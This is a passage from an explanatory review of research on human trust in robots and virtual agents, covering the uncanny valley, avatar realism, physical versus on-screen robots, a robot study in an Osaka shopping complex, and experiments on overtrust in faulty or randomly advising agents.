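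The two meta-analyses probably differ partly because most of the robots in Mara's studies weren't human-like enough to reach the valley, while many of the studies in Diel's were designed to reach it. But this explanation doesn't fit the 182 faces very well. The typical robot in Mara's data scored 2.61 for human-likeness on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 40% of the way along and almost exactly where Mathur and colleagues found the least-liked faces. Yet it scored 3.92 out of 5 for liking.

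Scores on the two scales probably don't mean the same thing. Someone who rates 182 faces, a third of them human, will give the humans the highest scores, while someone who sees only Nao has nothing to compare it with. Mathur's participants also judged still, expressionless faces, whereas most of Mara's robots moved, and people saw more than a face. These findings can all be right if people like many moderately human-like robots but dislike some blank, moderately human-like faces in photographs. Designers therefore can't treat any fixed percentage of human-likeness as safe.

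### Competing explanations for the dip

One long-standing explanation is that people feel uneasy when they can't tell whether something is a human or a machine. If so, they should like the most ambiguous faces least. But Mathur and colleagues found that the faces that split participants evenly between "robot" and "human" were much more human-like than the least-liked ones, and people did not dislike them on average. The researchers also tracked how participants moved the mouse towards an answer, because a wavering path suggests hesitation. They estimated that hesitation accounted for no more than 8% of the effect of human-likeness on liking, though the margins of error were wide.

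Ambiguity may add to people's unease about human-like robots. *Understanding the Uncanny* (2017) reports an experiment in which 72 participants viewed pictures of 60 robots and people. Both ambiguous appearance and unusual features made participants more averse to the human-like robots.

Another explanation is a mismatch between features, such as mechanical eyes in an otherwise human face, or a human face with a synthetic voice. This could explain why people disliked faces they easily recognised as robots, since a face can be clearly artificial and still have mismatched parts. Mathur and colleagues consider mismatch a promising alternative but did not test it. Alipour and colleagues cite an earlier review that found strong support for it. However, in Diel and colleagues' meta-analysis, neither swapped facial features nor mismatched voices had a significant effect on average.

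Mori suspected that eeriness is part of an instinct for self-preservation, which protects people from nearby dangers such as corpses. Later versions propose that uncanny faces look diseased or remind people of death. Eeriness tends to occur with disgust and fear, as this account predicts, but that doesn't show which feeling comes first. Altered pictures of animals also produced large effects (*g* = 1.94 in four studies). Resemblance to humans alone can't explain this, but departures from a familiar pattern or signs of disease might.

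Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, combine category uncertainty and mismatch in one model. They assume that people have expectations about what robots and humans look like, and feel less affinity for a figure the more it surprises them. If *y* is how human-like the figure looks, affinity is

A(y) = P(robot | y) × ln p(y | robot) + P(human | y) × ln p(y | human)

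Here P(robot | y) is the probability that the figure is a robot, given its appearance, and p(y | robot) is how likely a robot is to look like that. The logarithm is lower for a more surprising appearance. In Honda and colleagues' example, robots vary widely around a human-likeness of 0, and humans vary narrowly around 10. With their settings, the formula gives an affinity of −2.2 for a typical robot at 0, −3.8 for a figure at 6 and −1.5 for a typical human at 10. The figure at 6 has the lowest affinity because its appearance is unusual for a robot and even more unusual for a human. A fuller version of the model also lowers affinity when a figure's appearance and movement differ in human-likeness.

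The model shows how a valley could arise, but it may put the valley in the wrong place. With these settings, affinity is lowest at about 6.0, very near the point where a figure is equally likely to be a robot or a human (about 6.3). For the 182 real faces, the two points were a third of the scale apart.

Honda and colleagues also tested the model with morphed pictures. Blurring the picture that people judged made the dip shallower, as the model predicted. However, blurring also hides mismatched details and morphing flaws, so the result could have other explanations. The model also predicted that blurring a picture of a robot shown beforehand would make the in-between faces seem more familiar, because people would be less certain what robots look like, but this did not happen.

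### Does an eerie agent lose people's trust?

Mathur and Reichling tested trust with an investment game, much like the trust game Barrow and Moore used. According to Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over "Uncanny Valley"*, participants saw only a picture of each robot's face and staked imaginary money, but could earn a real bonus by playing well. The amount they entrusted followed a curve similar to the one for liking, with a smaller dip.

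Alipour and colleagues describe Mathur and Reichling's study as perhaps the strongest evidence that the uncanny valley directly reduces trust, which seems to overstate the findings. Mathur and Reichling concluded only that the valley "may subtly alter" trusting behaviour, and in Diel and colleagues' analysis the effect on how much money people entrusted was not significant.

Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, found a clearer dip in a trust game with 730 people. Participants generally sent more money to more human-like robots, but less to the almost-human robot in the valley. However, the researchers had generated five series of pictures and chosen the one with the deepest valley. The dip depends on a single picture, which might have seemed untrustworthy for reasons other than being almost human.

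In a follow-up, researchers told 150 participants whether the robot could feel pain and whether it could plan and control itself. Participants entrusted more money to a robot described as able to plan, and which of two pictures they saw made no significant difference. This suggests that information about a robot's abilities can outweigh its looks. But the pictures were the second and second-to-last in the series, and the dip was around the middle, so the follow-up probably did not include the uncanny picture.

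The wider evidence is mixed. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of uncanny agents and trust, or related outcomes such as credibility and willingness to buy. Of the 41 that tested the link, 17 reported a direct effect, 24 an indirect effect or one that depended on circumstances, and 10 no effect, with some studies reporting more than one of these results. The counts don't show how large the effects were, and Alipour and colleagues accepted each study's own claim to have found an uncanny valley.

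The methods are a bigger limitation. In 42 of the 53 studies, people judged agents without interacting with them, for example from pictures, videos or transcripts. In 46, people's trust was measured only by self-report. None of the studies measured trust through people's behaviour in a live interaction. They therefore provide evidence mainly on whether people think they would trust an eerie-looking agent, and very little on whether they would refuse its help.

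Several studies in the review suggest that other information can outweigh eeriness:

- Dai and MacDorman had 441 people consult a virtual doctor. A 3D-animated version looked eerier than either a cartoon or a real person, but eeriness did not affect how competent the doctor seemed or whether people intended to follow the advice. A good bedside manner made them more willing to follow it.
- Jung and colleagues showed 505 people pictures of robots presented as tutors or hotel clerks. Trust dipped at intermediate human-likeness in both jobs, but less for tutors.
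- Paetzel and Castellano had 48 people play a guessing game with a robot head whose face was designed to be uncanny. It made people uncomfortable at first, but less so after it had introduced itself in a two-minute recording.

Age may matter too. In a study of 255 people by Tu and colleagues, adults under 60 trusted robot faces less when they looked almost human, while older adults trusted faces more the more human they looked. If this holds up, tests on students could understate how well human-like robots suit elderly care. Familiarity with robots or films about them might also explain the difference, in which case it could disappear as today's younger adults age.

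### Realistic avatars

Designers can vary realism more easily in avatars than in robots. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, pooled 13 studies with 2,343 participants. They classed avatars as low realism (such as cartoons), medium realism (human proportions, but stylised or blurred) or high realism (detailed skin and human anatomy).

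They used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two options even when few studies tested them side by side. If some studies compare cartoons with medium-realism avatars and others compare medium with high realism, adding the two differences gives an indirect comparison of cartoons with high realism.

People found highly realistic avatars more attractive than medium- or low-realism ones. They also rated them as more trustworthy than low-realism avatars, though the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.046). The difference in trustworthiness between high- and medium-realism avatars was not significant. Trust showed no sign of a dip at medium realism.

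Tao and colleagues ranked the levels of realism for eeriness, using a score that estimates how often each level outranks the others. Medium realism scored 74.5%, high realism 44.7% and low realism 30.9%, which looks like a valley. Tao and colleagues describe medium-realism avatars as provoking the strongest eeriness, but only five studies measured it. None of the differences between levels was significant, and a ranking puts one level first even when the differences are due to chance.

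The three categories are also too broad to test Mori's idea properly. An almost-human avatar with slightly wrong eyes would probably count as highly realistic, along with avatars that have no obvious flaws. The average for high realism could therefore be good even if some of those avatars were very eerie. Still, the results suggest to designers that realism does not generally reduce people's trust in an avatar.

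### Animal-like and cartoon faces

Mori proposed giving up imitation instead. He pointed out that glasses look nothing like eyes but can still be attractive, and suggested that stylish prosthetic hands might be more popular than realistic ones. Robots can likewise have animal or cartoon faces, which people don't compare with real human faces in the same way.

University of Glasgow researchers tested some of these alternatives on Qoobo, a cushion-like robot with a tail. According to Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026), 24 volunteers wore augmented-reality headsets that placed virtual faces on the robot's body. The researchers combined five styles of face (animal, robot, emoji, anime and eyes alone) with five kinds of sound, including cat noises, human-like vocal sounds and music. Volunteers ranked the combinations by how clearly they expressed emotion,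 how much empathy they evoked and how well they suited the robot.

Anime-style faces ranked as high as animal-like ones, even though they are not based on real animals. The researchers think this is because anime faces can be more expressive than animal faces without seeming uncanny. Volunteers found emotions easier to read in human-like sounds than in animal sounds, but they liked the human-like sounds less.

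None of the faces was almost human, so the experiment can't show whether a cartoon face avoids a drop that a realistic one would cause. It also measured appeal and empathy rather than trust. It had only 24 volunteers and one unusual robot, a cushion with a tail, so it is better evidence about what suits that robot than about what a hospital or hotel robot should look like.

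## Physical robots compared with screens, and robots in public places

Most of the studies of eerie robots used pictures or videos. Their results apply to real robots only if people react to a robot on a screen much as they would to one in front of them. This also matters to buyers, because an animated assistant on a tablet costs a hospital far less than a humanoid robot.

### Having a physical body and being in the room

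Unlike an animated receptionist, a robot at a reception desk has a physical body and is in the same room as the visitor. In *The benefit of being physically present*, Li (2015) surveyed 33 experiments and compared three kinds of agent to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Agent | Physical body | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| Robot beside the person | Yes | Yes |
| The same robot on video | Yes | No |
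| Animated figure on a screen | No | No |

Researchers who compare only a robot in the room with an animated figure on a screen can't tell whether any difference in people's responses comes from the robot's physical body or from its presence in the room.

Li's survey found that people generally responded better to a robot in the room than to either kind of agent on a screen, and Li attributed this to the robot's presence rather than to its physical body. Li counted how many results favoured each but did not combine the sizes of the effects, so the survey shows that the advantage was common but not how large it was.

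The table lacks a fourth combination, an agent with no physical body that still seems to be in the room. Augmented-reality headsets can produce this by showing a robot in the wearer's real surroundings, but researchers have mostly used headsets in other ways. *A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of social robots in virtual, augmented or mixed reality. Twenty used virtual reality, which replaces the wearer's view of the room, and 15 gave participants no way to interact with the robot.

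### A request to throw books away

In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011) compared a humanoid robot in the room with the same robot on live video. Participants moved books around an office at the robot's request. After some ordinary requests, it asked them to put books in a rubbish bin.

People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it, whether it was in the room or on a screen. When it was in the room, they were more likely to throw the books away and kept a greater distance from it. The ordinary requests probably could not have revealed a difference, because almost anyone will move a book from one shelf to another.

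Bainbridge and colleagues treated the strange request as a test of trust, since someone who throws away a good book has to assume that the robot has a reason. But people may also find it more awkward to refuse a robot in the room than one on video. If the video made it harder to see what the robot wanted, participants may have hesitated because they thought they had misunderstood. A follow-up study could ask participants what they think the robot wants before they decide whether to do it.

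### Meta-analyses that found no clear difference

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch's 2021 meta-analysis of human-like robots included physical robots and pictures of robots. Human-like features had similar average benefits in both, but only physical robots showed a benefit for every type of outcome.

The similar averages support using pictures to find out which of two designs people will prefer, but they do not mean that people respond equally well to a robot and a picture of it. Suppose people in the same room as the robots rate a human-like one 5 and a mechanical one 4, while people looking at pictures rate them 4 and 3. Human-likeness adds one point in both groups, but the people in the room rate each robot one point higher.

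Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of presence directly in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, a meta-analysis of 34 studies that compared people's interactions with a physical robot and with a screen or virtual-reality version of the same type of robot. They report the results as correlations. Their tables list the screen and virtual versions as the condition under test, so a negative correlation presumably means a weaker response to those versions. The last column converts each correlation to the chance that someone with the physical robot scores higher than someone with the other version.

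| Response | Results pooled | Correlation (95% interval) | Chance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.15) | 51% (41% to 60%) |
| Social presence | 9 | −0.12 (−0.41 to 0.16) | 57% (41% to 74%) |
| Engagement | 9 | −0.19 (−0.42 to 0.04) | 61% (48% to 74%) |

None of the three differences is significant, and Esterwood and colleagues conclude that screen and virtual robots are workable substitutes for physical ones in research. That conclusion is fairly reasonable for anthropomorphism. For engagement, the data are compatible with no difference, but also with physical robots being much more engaging. None of the three intervals is narrow enough to show that the versions are equivalent.

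The results also varied a lot around the averages. Between 64% and 79% of the variation could not be explained by chance, even after Esterwood and colleagues removed outliers, including three of the 12 results on social presence. Physical presence may therefore help in some settings and not in others.

In a 2022 follow-up, Roesler and colleagues found that a physical body affected objective outcomes, such as behaviour, but not subjective ones, such as ratings. Esterwood and colleagues say their results contradict this, because they found no significant difference in engagement on objective measures such as gaze or interaction time. But they had only five such results, and the interval runs from −0.61 to 0.26, so they could easily have missed the effect Roesler and colleagues reported.

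Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found that people in a simulated threat-identification task trusted a robot's advice about equally whether it was in the room or on a screen.

### Size, gaze and novelty

When a physical robot does have an advantage over one on a screen, the reason may be how large it looks rather than its physical presence. A robot 60 centimetres tall, seen from a metre away, fills about 33 degrees of a person's view. A 15-centimetre image of it on a laptop 60 centimetres away fills about 14 degrees. People might pay more attention to the physical robot simply because it looks more than twice as tall.

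Gaze is also harder to read on a screen. A face looking straight out of a flat picture seems to look at viewers wherever they stand, and it is hard to tell which object in the room a face on a screen is looking at. In *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (Campos and Adorno, 2024), participants had to point at coloured boxes around a room in the right order while an animated woman on a screen spoke to them. In one version, she also used facial expressions and looked at the correct box. One participant complained that she kept looking the other way when she was looking at the correct box. Others seem not to have looked at the screen at all.

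If a robot's gaze is clearer when it is in the room, that could explain some of the benefits people attribute to its body. IWM (2025), a research institute in Tübingen, reports six experiments with almost 1,900 participants on people's willingness to help robots. People helped sooner when they felt that the robot was making eye contact, whereas how human it looked was not decisive. A robot on a screen that seems to stare past people might get less help for that reason alone.

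Virtual reality can remove some of these differences because it can show a robot at full size, in depth and looking at particular objects. In Esterwood and colleagues' data, the average difference in social presence was −0.25 for robots on screens but almost exactly zero for robots in virtual reality. We would expect this if size and gaze mattered and a physical body did not. However, the virtual-reality average is inconclusive because it comes from only four results, with an interval from −0.45 to 0.45.

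Novelty is the hardest difference between robots and screens to remove. Most people see screens all day and have rarely met a robot. *User Experiences With a Social Robot for Cardiometabolic Risk Assessment* reports a study in Uppsala in which the robot head Furhat assessed people's risk of heart and metabolic disease. None of the participants had interacted with a robot before. Most were excited, and a 51-year-old woman said she felt lucky to have met one. A tablet asking the same questions would hardly have had that effect. Novelty can also favour the virtual version. Helgert and colleagues list novelty effects among the problems in headset studies, because many participants had little experience of headsets.

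### A screen agent and a small humanoid

Campos and Adorno ran one experiment with a screen agent and another with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Both compared explicit communication (speech, sounds and information on a screen) with a mixed version that added implicit signals, such as gaze and facial expressions.

The animated woman made a somewhat better impression with the mixed version. Among the 26 people in the analysis, the estimated gain in acceptance was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The probability that the gain was larger than 0.1, which Campos and Adorno had set as the smallest difference worth counting, was 88%. The probabilities for seeming sociable and being easy to understand were about 92% and 93%. The mixed version had no clear effect on speed or errors.

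In the second experiment, people memorised a sequence of colours and rebuilt it with blocks while NAO looked at the correct group of blocks and changed its eye colours to look happy or sad. Easy sequences had four colours and stayed on the screen for four seconds, while difficult ones had eight and stayed for two. The mixed version again improved impressions of the agent. It affected the number of errors only in the difficult task, but people saw the interaction as more efficient in both tasks, which had not clearly happened with the screen agent.

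The gain in perceived efficiency may not be due to NAO's body, because Campos and Adorno changed the task along with the agent. People had a better reason to watch NAO because the blocks tested their memory, whereas in the first experiment they could point at the boxes without any help. The two experiments provide good evidence that gaze and expressions improve people's impressions of quite different agents, but they don't test whether a body helps.

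The screen agent did influence some people's answers. In a second part of the task, participants counted objects in pictures around the room, and the agent suggested an answer when it detected them looking at one. Campos and Adorno think that at least four participants never found the pictures and typed in the agent's suggestions. Four others entered wrong numbers although the agent had given them the right ones. Neither response shows well-calibrated trust, and the difference between the two responses is at least as striking as any difference between the agents.

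### Three robots in an Osaka shopping complex

Unlike laboratory volunteers, who have agreed to spend time with a robot, most people who come across one in a public place have other things to do. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) call them "incidentally copresent persons" in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, a study of Germany and Japan.

Suemitsu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Designing robot-to-robot interaction*, observed 1,379 such people in a corridor of a commercial complex in Osaka in July 2023. Three puppet-like robots stood in a row: a sheep, a man in black clothes and sunglasses, and a dog. A hidden operator spoke through the middle robot and chose its gestures, so Suemitsu and colleagues call it an avatar.

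The researchers compared three arrangements:

- **Responding robots:** The operator spoke to passers-by through the middle robot, and the sheep and dog automatically praised what it said with remarks such as "Amazing!" and "Genius!"
- **Middle robot only:** The operator spoke through the middle robot, but the other two did not respond.
- **Side robots only:** The sheep and dog talked about the complex, while the middle robot stayed silent.

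Each arrangement ran for half an hour on each of three days, in a different order each day. Two people not involved in the research then watched the videos and coded four behaviours: looking (facing the middle robot for at least a second), approaching (moving closer while facing it), talking (speaking while facing it) and taking a flyer from beside the robots.

| | Responding robots | Middle robot only | Side robots only |
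|---|---|---|---|
| Passers-by | 479 | 478 | 422 |
| Looked at the middle robot | 318 (66%) | 298 (62%) | 245 (58%) |
| Approached it | 19 (4.0%) | 3 (0.6%) | 4 (0.9%) |
| Talked to it | 6 (1.3%) | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Took a flyer | 4 (0.8%) | 0 | 4 (0.9%) |

Only approaching differed significantly between the arrangements. After adjusting for differences between the half-hour periods, Suemitsu and colleagues estimate that the odds of approaching were 6.7 times as high with the responding robots as with the middle robot alone. The interval around this estimate runs from 1.4 to 32, so the true advantage could be modest or very large.

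A single half-hour, with only 100 passers-by, accounted for eight of the 19 approaches made to the middle robot while the others were responding, and for five of the six conversations. People who walk together tend to stop together, so a family or a group of friends could account for several of these. Without that half-hour, the approach rate falls from 4.0% to 2.9%, still well above the rates for the other arrangements.

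A rougher check treats each half-hour as a single observation. The responding robots had the highest approach rate on all three days. If the arrangement made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in 27 (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3). The effect is therefore probably real, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of passers-by.

The coding of approaches was also less certain than the 99% agreement between the two coders implies. Most people plainly did not approach, so the coders were bound to agree about them. The coders initially disagreed about 12 of the 30 people whom at least one of them had marked as approaching, and settled these cases by discussion.

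Suemitsu and colleagues suggest that the praise worked as social proof, meaning that people take an interest in what others seem to find interesting. Alternatively, three robots talking and moving may simply have been more noticeable than one. The researchers did not measure how much the robots talked or moved in each arrangement. The operator could also hear the sheep and dog, and may have performed more enthusiastically because of them. A better test would compare the praise with equally lively remarks from the side robots about the weather. The experiment had no screen version, so it can't show whether physical robots stop more people than animated ones would.

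### Why a glance is not trust

Sixty-two per cent of passers-by looked at the middle robot, but only 1.9% approached it and 0.5% spoke to it. An operator who counted glances as engagement could report that the robot had engaged most visitors, even though only seven people spoke to it in four and a half hours.

None of the four behaviours required trust, which means relying on something that could let you down. Looking at a robot carries no risk, and people may do it out of suspicion or only to avoid walking into it. Even someone who took a flyer risked only having to throw it away.

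Researchers could test trust in a shopping complex by having a robot recommend a restaurant or give directions, then seeing who follows its advice. Suemitsu and colleagues cite earlier work in which several robots that approached customers together increased purchases. Buying something comes closer to showing trust because it costs money, although customers may be trusting the product more than the robot.

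People can also avoid a robot because they don't want to be seen with it. Some participants in Uppsala worried that others would laugh at them for talking to one. Someone with this worry might trust the robot's health advice but still walk past it in a busy corridor, so a low approach rate does not prove distrust either.

### Attitudes before and after meeting a robot

Surveys can reach people who would never volunteer for an experiment with a robot. *People Don’t Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens* (Koetsier, 2026) reports on a survey in which 78% of respondents were negative about humanoids. Few people have used a humanoid, so such a survey mainly measures what they imagine one would be like. This may help explain why the result seems to conflict with the excitement in Uppsala. People can also enjoy a short conversation with a robot head and still not want a humanoid at home.

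Meeting a robot may change people's opinions of robots. In a University of Potsdam press release, *Beginn einer wundervollen Freundschaft?* ("The start of a wonderful friendship?"), Zimmermann (2026) reports that interaction is decisive for whether people accept robots. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of imagined and real encounters is consistent with this. The IWM experiments found that people who knew more about robots were more willing to help them. Knowledge and experience may not be the cause, though, because people who already like robots are more likely to read about them and try them out. To measure the effect of contact, researchers would have to decide at random who meets the robot.

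Using a robot does not always make people more willing to accept it. *A review of older adults' acceptance of health monitoring tools* describes a French study by Wu and colleagues in which 11 people, aged 79 on average, used an assistive robot called Kompaï. They found it easy to use and amusing, but not useful, and the experience did not change their acceptance of it. A study this small could detect only a large change. Still, the result makes sense, because trying a robot shows people what it can do, which will raise their opinion only if it does something they need.

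### Does the interest last?

The Osaka experiment recorded people's reactions as they walked past, when a robot is most novel. *Interactive Robots as Social Partners and Peer Tutors for Children* (Kanda, Hirano and colleagues, 2004) reports a study that tracked individual children's visits to two English-speaking humanoid robots over 18 days in a Japanese elementary school. First- and sixth-grade pupils could approach the robots freely, and wore electronic tags so that the researchers could count who came and how often.

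The children interacted with the robots frequently in the first week, but much less by the second. Anyone evaluating the robots after only a few days would have judged them a success. The children who spent more time with a robot in the second week improved more in English. The robot may have taught them something, or the children who were keener to learn may have kept coming back.

The robots' limited conversation may have contributed to the decline. They could say about 300 sentences and recognise about 50 words, so regular visitors would soon have heard most of what they could say. A robot with a modern language model would take longer to run out of things to say, but children could still lose interest in talking to it.

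A robot's behaviour can matter over the long term, even between robots with the same body. Campos and Adorno describe a long-term study by Tanaka and colleagues of elderly women who lived alone. Some had a robot that talked and nodded, and others had the same robot without these abilities. The results suggested that the talking robot improved the women's cognitive functions and other aspects of daily life. Both groups had a robot at home, so a robot's physical presence alone can't explain the difference.

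## Experiments in which the agent makes mistakes

Most of the agents in the experiments so far did their jobs properly, so people were right to trust them. An experiment with a faultless agent can't show whether people's trust matches the agent's reliability. Suppose one person accepts 95% of an agent's advice whether it is right or wrong, while another accepts 85% of the right advice and 15% of the wrong advice. The first person does better if the agent makes no mistakes. If half of the advice is wrong, the first person judges only 50% of it correctly, and the second 85%.

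Before people have seen an agent work, they have little to judge it by except its looks, its manner and what they have heard about it. In *Brains or Beauty*, where virtual agents helped people search for answers, an agent's attractiveness had more effect than its reliability on how trustworthy and accurate it seemed. Experience should correct such expectations. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) cites an analysis of 11 articles in which performance had the strongest association with trust in robots (*r* = 0.34). But to learn from an agent's mistake, people have to notice it and decide whether it makes the agent's next piece of advice less likely to be right.

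### A robot guide in a staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people would follow an unreliable robot in an emergency. Twenty-six participants first followed a robot to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the staging. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. When it guided badly, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. While the participant was busy behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, not to the marked exit they had come in by.

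All 26 participants followed the robot, including 13 who had seen it make mistakes minutes earlier. The 95% interval for the share of people who would follow it after seeing those mistakes starts at about 75%, so a large majority would probably do the same. But following the robot was not clearly a bad decision, because it was pointing to a real exit and the smoke was in the hallway that led back to the other exit.

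Smaller follow-up tests provide better evidence of over-reliance. In some, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In others, it pointed to a dark room that had furniture in the way and no visible exit. Some people still followed it, and most did not take the safe route back the way they had come. Only 16 of the 42 volunteers took part in these tests, too few to give reliable percentages for each kind of failure.

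The researchers suspect that people under time pressure treated the robot as an authority. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. In any of these cases, following the robot would not show that they trusted it.

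Robinette, Howard and Wagner found the opposite in experiments with virtual mazes. They recruited 235 people online and, before each of two mazes, let them choose whether to use a robot guide. Self-reported trust was 53% lower when the robot had guided people badly. People who said they trusted the robot also tended to choose it (correlation 0.745).

The maze results apply only to failures that people notice. In pilot tests, Robinette and colleagues had to drop several kinds of failure because participants took too long to realise anything was wrong. Some followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was.

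Later virtual evacuation experiments varied what participants could see besides the robot. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports how many participants followed either one robot that led them all the way out or a series of robots that each pointed to the next.

| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed the way |
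|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake by the robot | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running in the other direction | 45% | 2% |
| Both the mistake and the crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

When a robot led the way, an earlier mistake had less effect than the crowd, but the two together had the largest effect. If the mistake and the crowd had each changed the odds of following independently, about 29% of people who saw both would still have followed the robot. People may overlook a robot's mistake until they have reason to think another option is better. In the staged fire, participants had no crowd to follow. Wagner warns against relying on simulations alone, because his laboratory has had mixed results when trying to confirm them with physical robots.

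### Random advice about whom to attack

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied advice whose quality people could not check. Participants took part in a simulated drone mission with 12 targets. For each target, they saw eight images in quick succession, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether the symbol had marked an enemy or a civilian. An agent then agreed or disagreed with them at random, each half the time. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

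The agent introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers reminded participants that errors could kill children. Participants received no feedback during the task on whether they or the agent had been right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their answer when the agent disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the agent agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
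| Reversed their decision about the missile when the agent disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the agent disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The figures for the first experiment imply that, when the agent disagreed, participants abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they did not defer to the agent blindly. The figures for the second experiment imply that people gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues report the reverse.

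People who changed their answers had been less confident in them than people who did not (49 against 66 out of 100 in the first experiment). Participants in the second experiment rated the agent as better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 out of 5). Someone who believes this should switch whenever they disagree with the agent, since there are only two possible answers. The participants' main error was therefore to assume that the agent was good at the task.

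With only 12 targets, participants had little chance to correct that assumption. If a person is right 72% of the time, an agent that is right 90% of the time would disagree with them about 32% of the time, or on about four of the 12 targets. The random agent disagreed on six. Few people would notice the difference, and fewer still would conclude that the agent was guessing. The experiments are good evidence that people start out trusting such an agent too much, but they do not show that people ignore its mistakes. The experiments also did not include a human adviser for comparison, so people might defer just as much to a confident stranger.

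The first experiment compared a life-sized humanoid in the room with a projection of the same height. Physical presence made no significant difference to how far people followed the advice, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval is consistent with presence cutting the effect of disagreement on the odds to about a quarter or more than tripling it.

The second experiment compared three on-screen agents. People changed their answers after 67.9% of disagreements with an expressive humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that had a camera but no human shape, and 65.1% with the same machine when it gave its verdicts as text. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that human-like interaction modestly increases trust, mostly through speech rather than appearance. Even this modest claim may be too strong, because the text version trailed the other two by only three to four percentage points, which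 could be due to chance. The test that found the differences statistically significant also depends on the rare cases in which people changed their answer after the agent agreed.

In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement containing false details, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. The robot's appearance again made no difference to how far the statement misled them, even when the researchers drew attention to how much they trusted it. An eerie face may therefore make people dislike a robot without making them check what it tells them.

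People sometimes follow a robot even when they can see a safe alternative. In a game described in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, participants could pick a visible brick of the highest possible value, but a humanoid robot indicated one they could not see. In about 30% of cases, they took the hidden brick. They may have trusted the robot too much or wanted to be kind to it.

### Does human-likeness protect trust?

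De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, ran three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the agent was more human-like, and this effect was larger when people were more uncertain. Human-like efforts to repair trust, such as apologies, largely removed the differences between the agents.

De Visser and colleagues call this trust resilience. Here the advice was getting worse, so people whose trust held up were relying on an adviser they should have started to doubt. Resilience is useful, however, when a mistake is unusual for the agent. An adviser that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten attempts, and someone who abandoned it after the first mistake would lose a lot of good advice.

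The finding may not be robust either. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* describes a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The agents' reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50% and finally zero. The decline in trust varied between agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. If the researchers divided the words evenly, each agent gave advice on only about six words at each level of reliability, which left little time for differences in resilience to develop. The result weakens the case for resilience but does not rule it out.

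### An expressive robot that breaks the rules of conversation

A newer experiment found a possible disadvantage of human-likeness. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied how people reacted when the humanoid robot Pepper behaved badly. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. For the other half, it used the same script but stayed still and gave none of these signals. A hidden operator controlled the robot in both conditions.

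Each man had three sessions with the robot. He chatted with it for four minutes about a subject such as travel, then chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island and heard the robot argue for another. He also ranked five paintings and could revise his ranking after hearing the robot's critique. The robot behaved well in the first two sessions. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted and asked him to repeat himself.

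Trust fell sharply with both versions, and the robot's influence over the men's choices fell by more than half. Some of that loss of influence was sensible, because an illogical argument is a poor reason to change one's mind. Holbrook's participants heard no reasons they could assess, which may be why bad advice influenced them so much more.

With the expressive robot, men whose trust fell also tended to follow its suggestions less. With the still robot, trust and behaviour were only loosely linked. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* also reports that trust declined "faster and more dramatically" with the expressive robot. Topoglu and colleagues' summary supports this less clearly. They report that expressiveness amplified the effects of errors, but their evidence is stronger brain responses and closer links between the measures, not a larger fall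 in trust.

### What the brain and hormone measures can show

Topoglu and colleagues measured brain activity with functional near-infrared spectroscopy. Sensors on the head shine near-infrared light through the skull and detect changes in blood oxygen, which rises in active areas of the brain. People can sit up and talk during the recording, which is difficult in a brain scanner, but the signal lags behind brain activity by several seconds and comes only from near the brain's surface.

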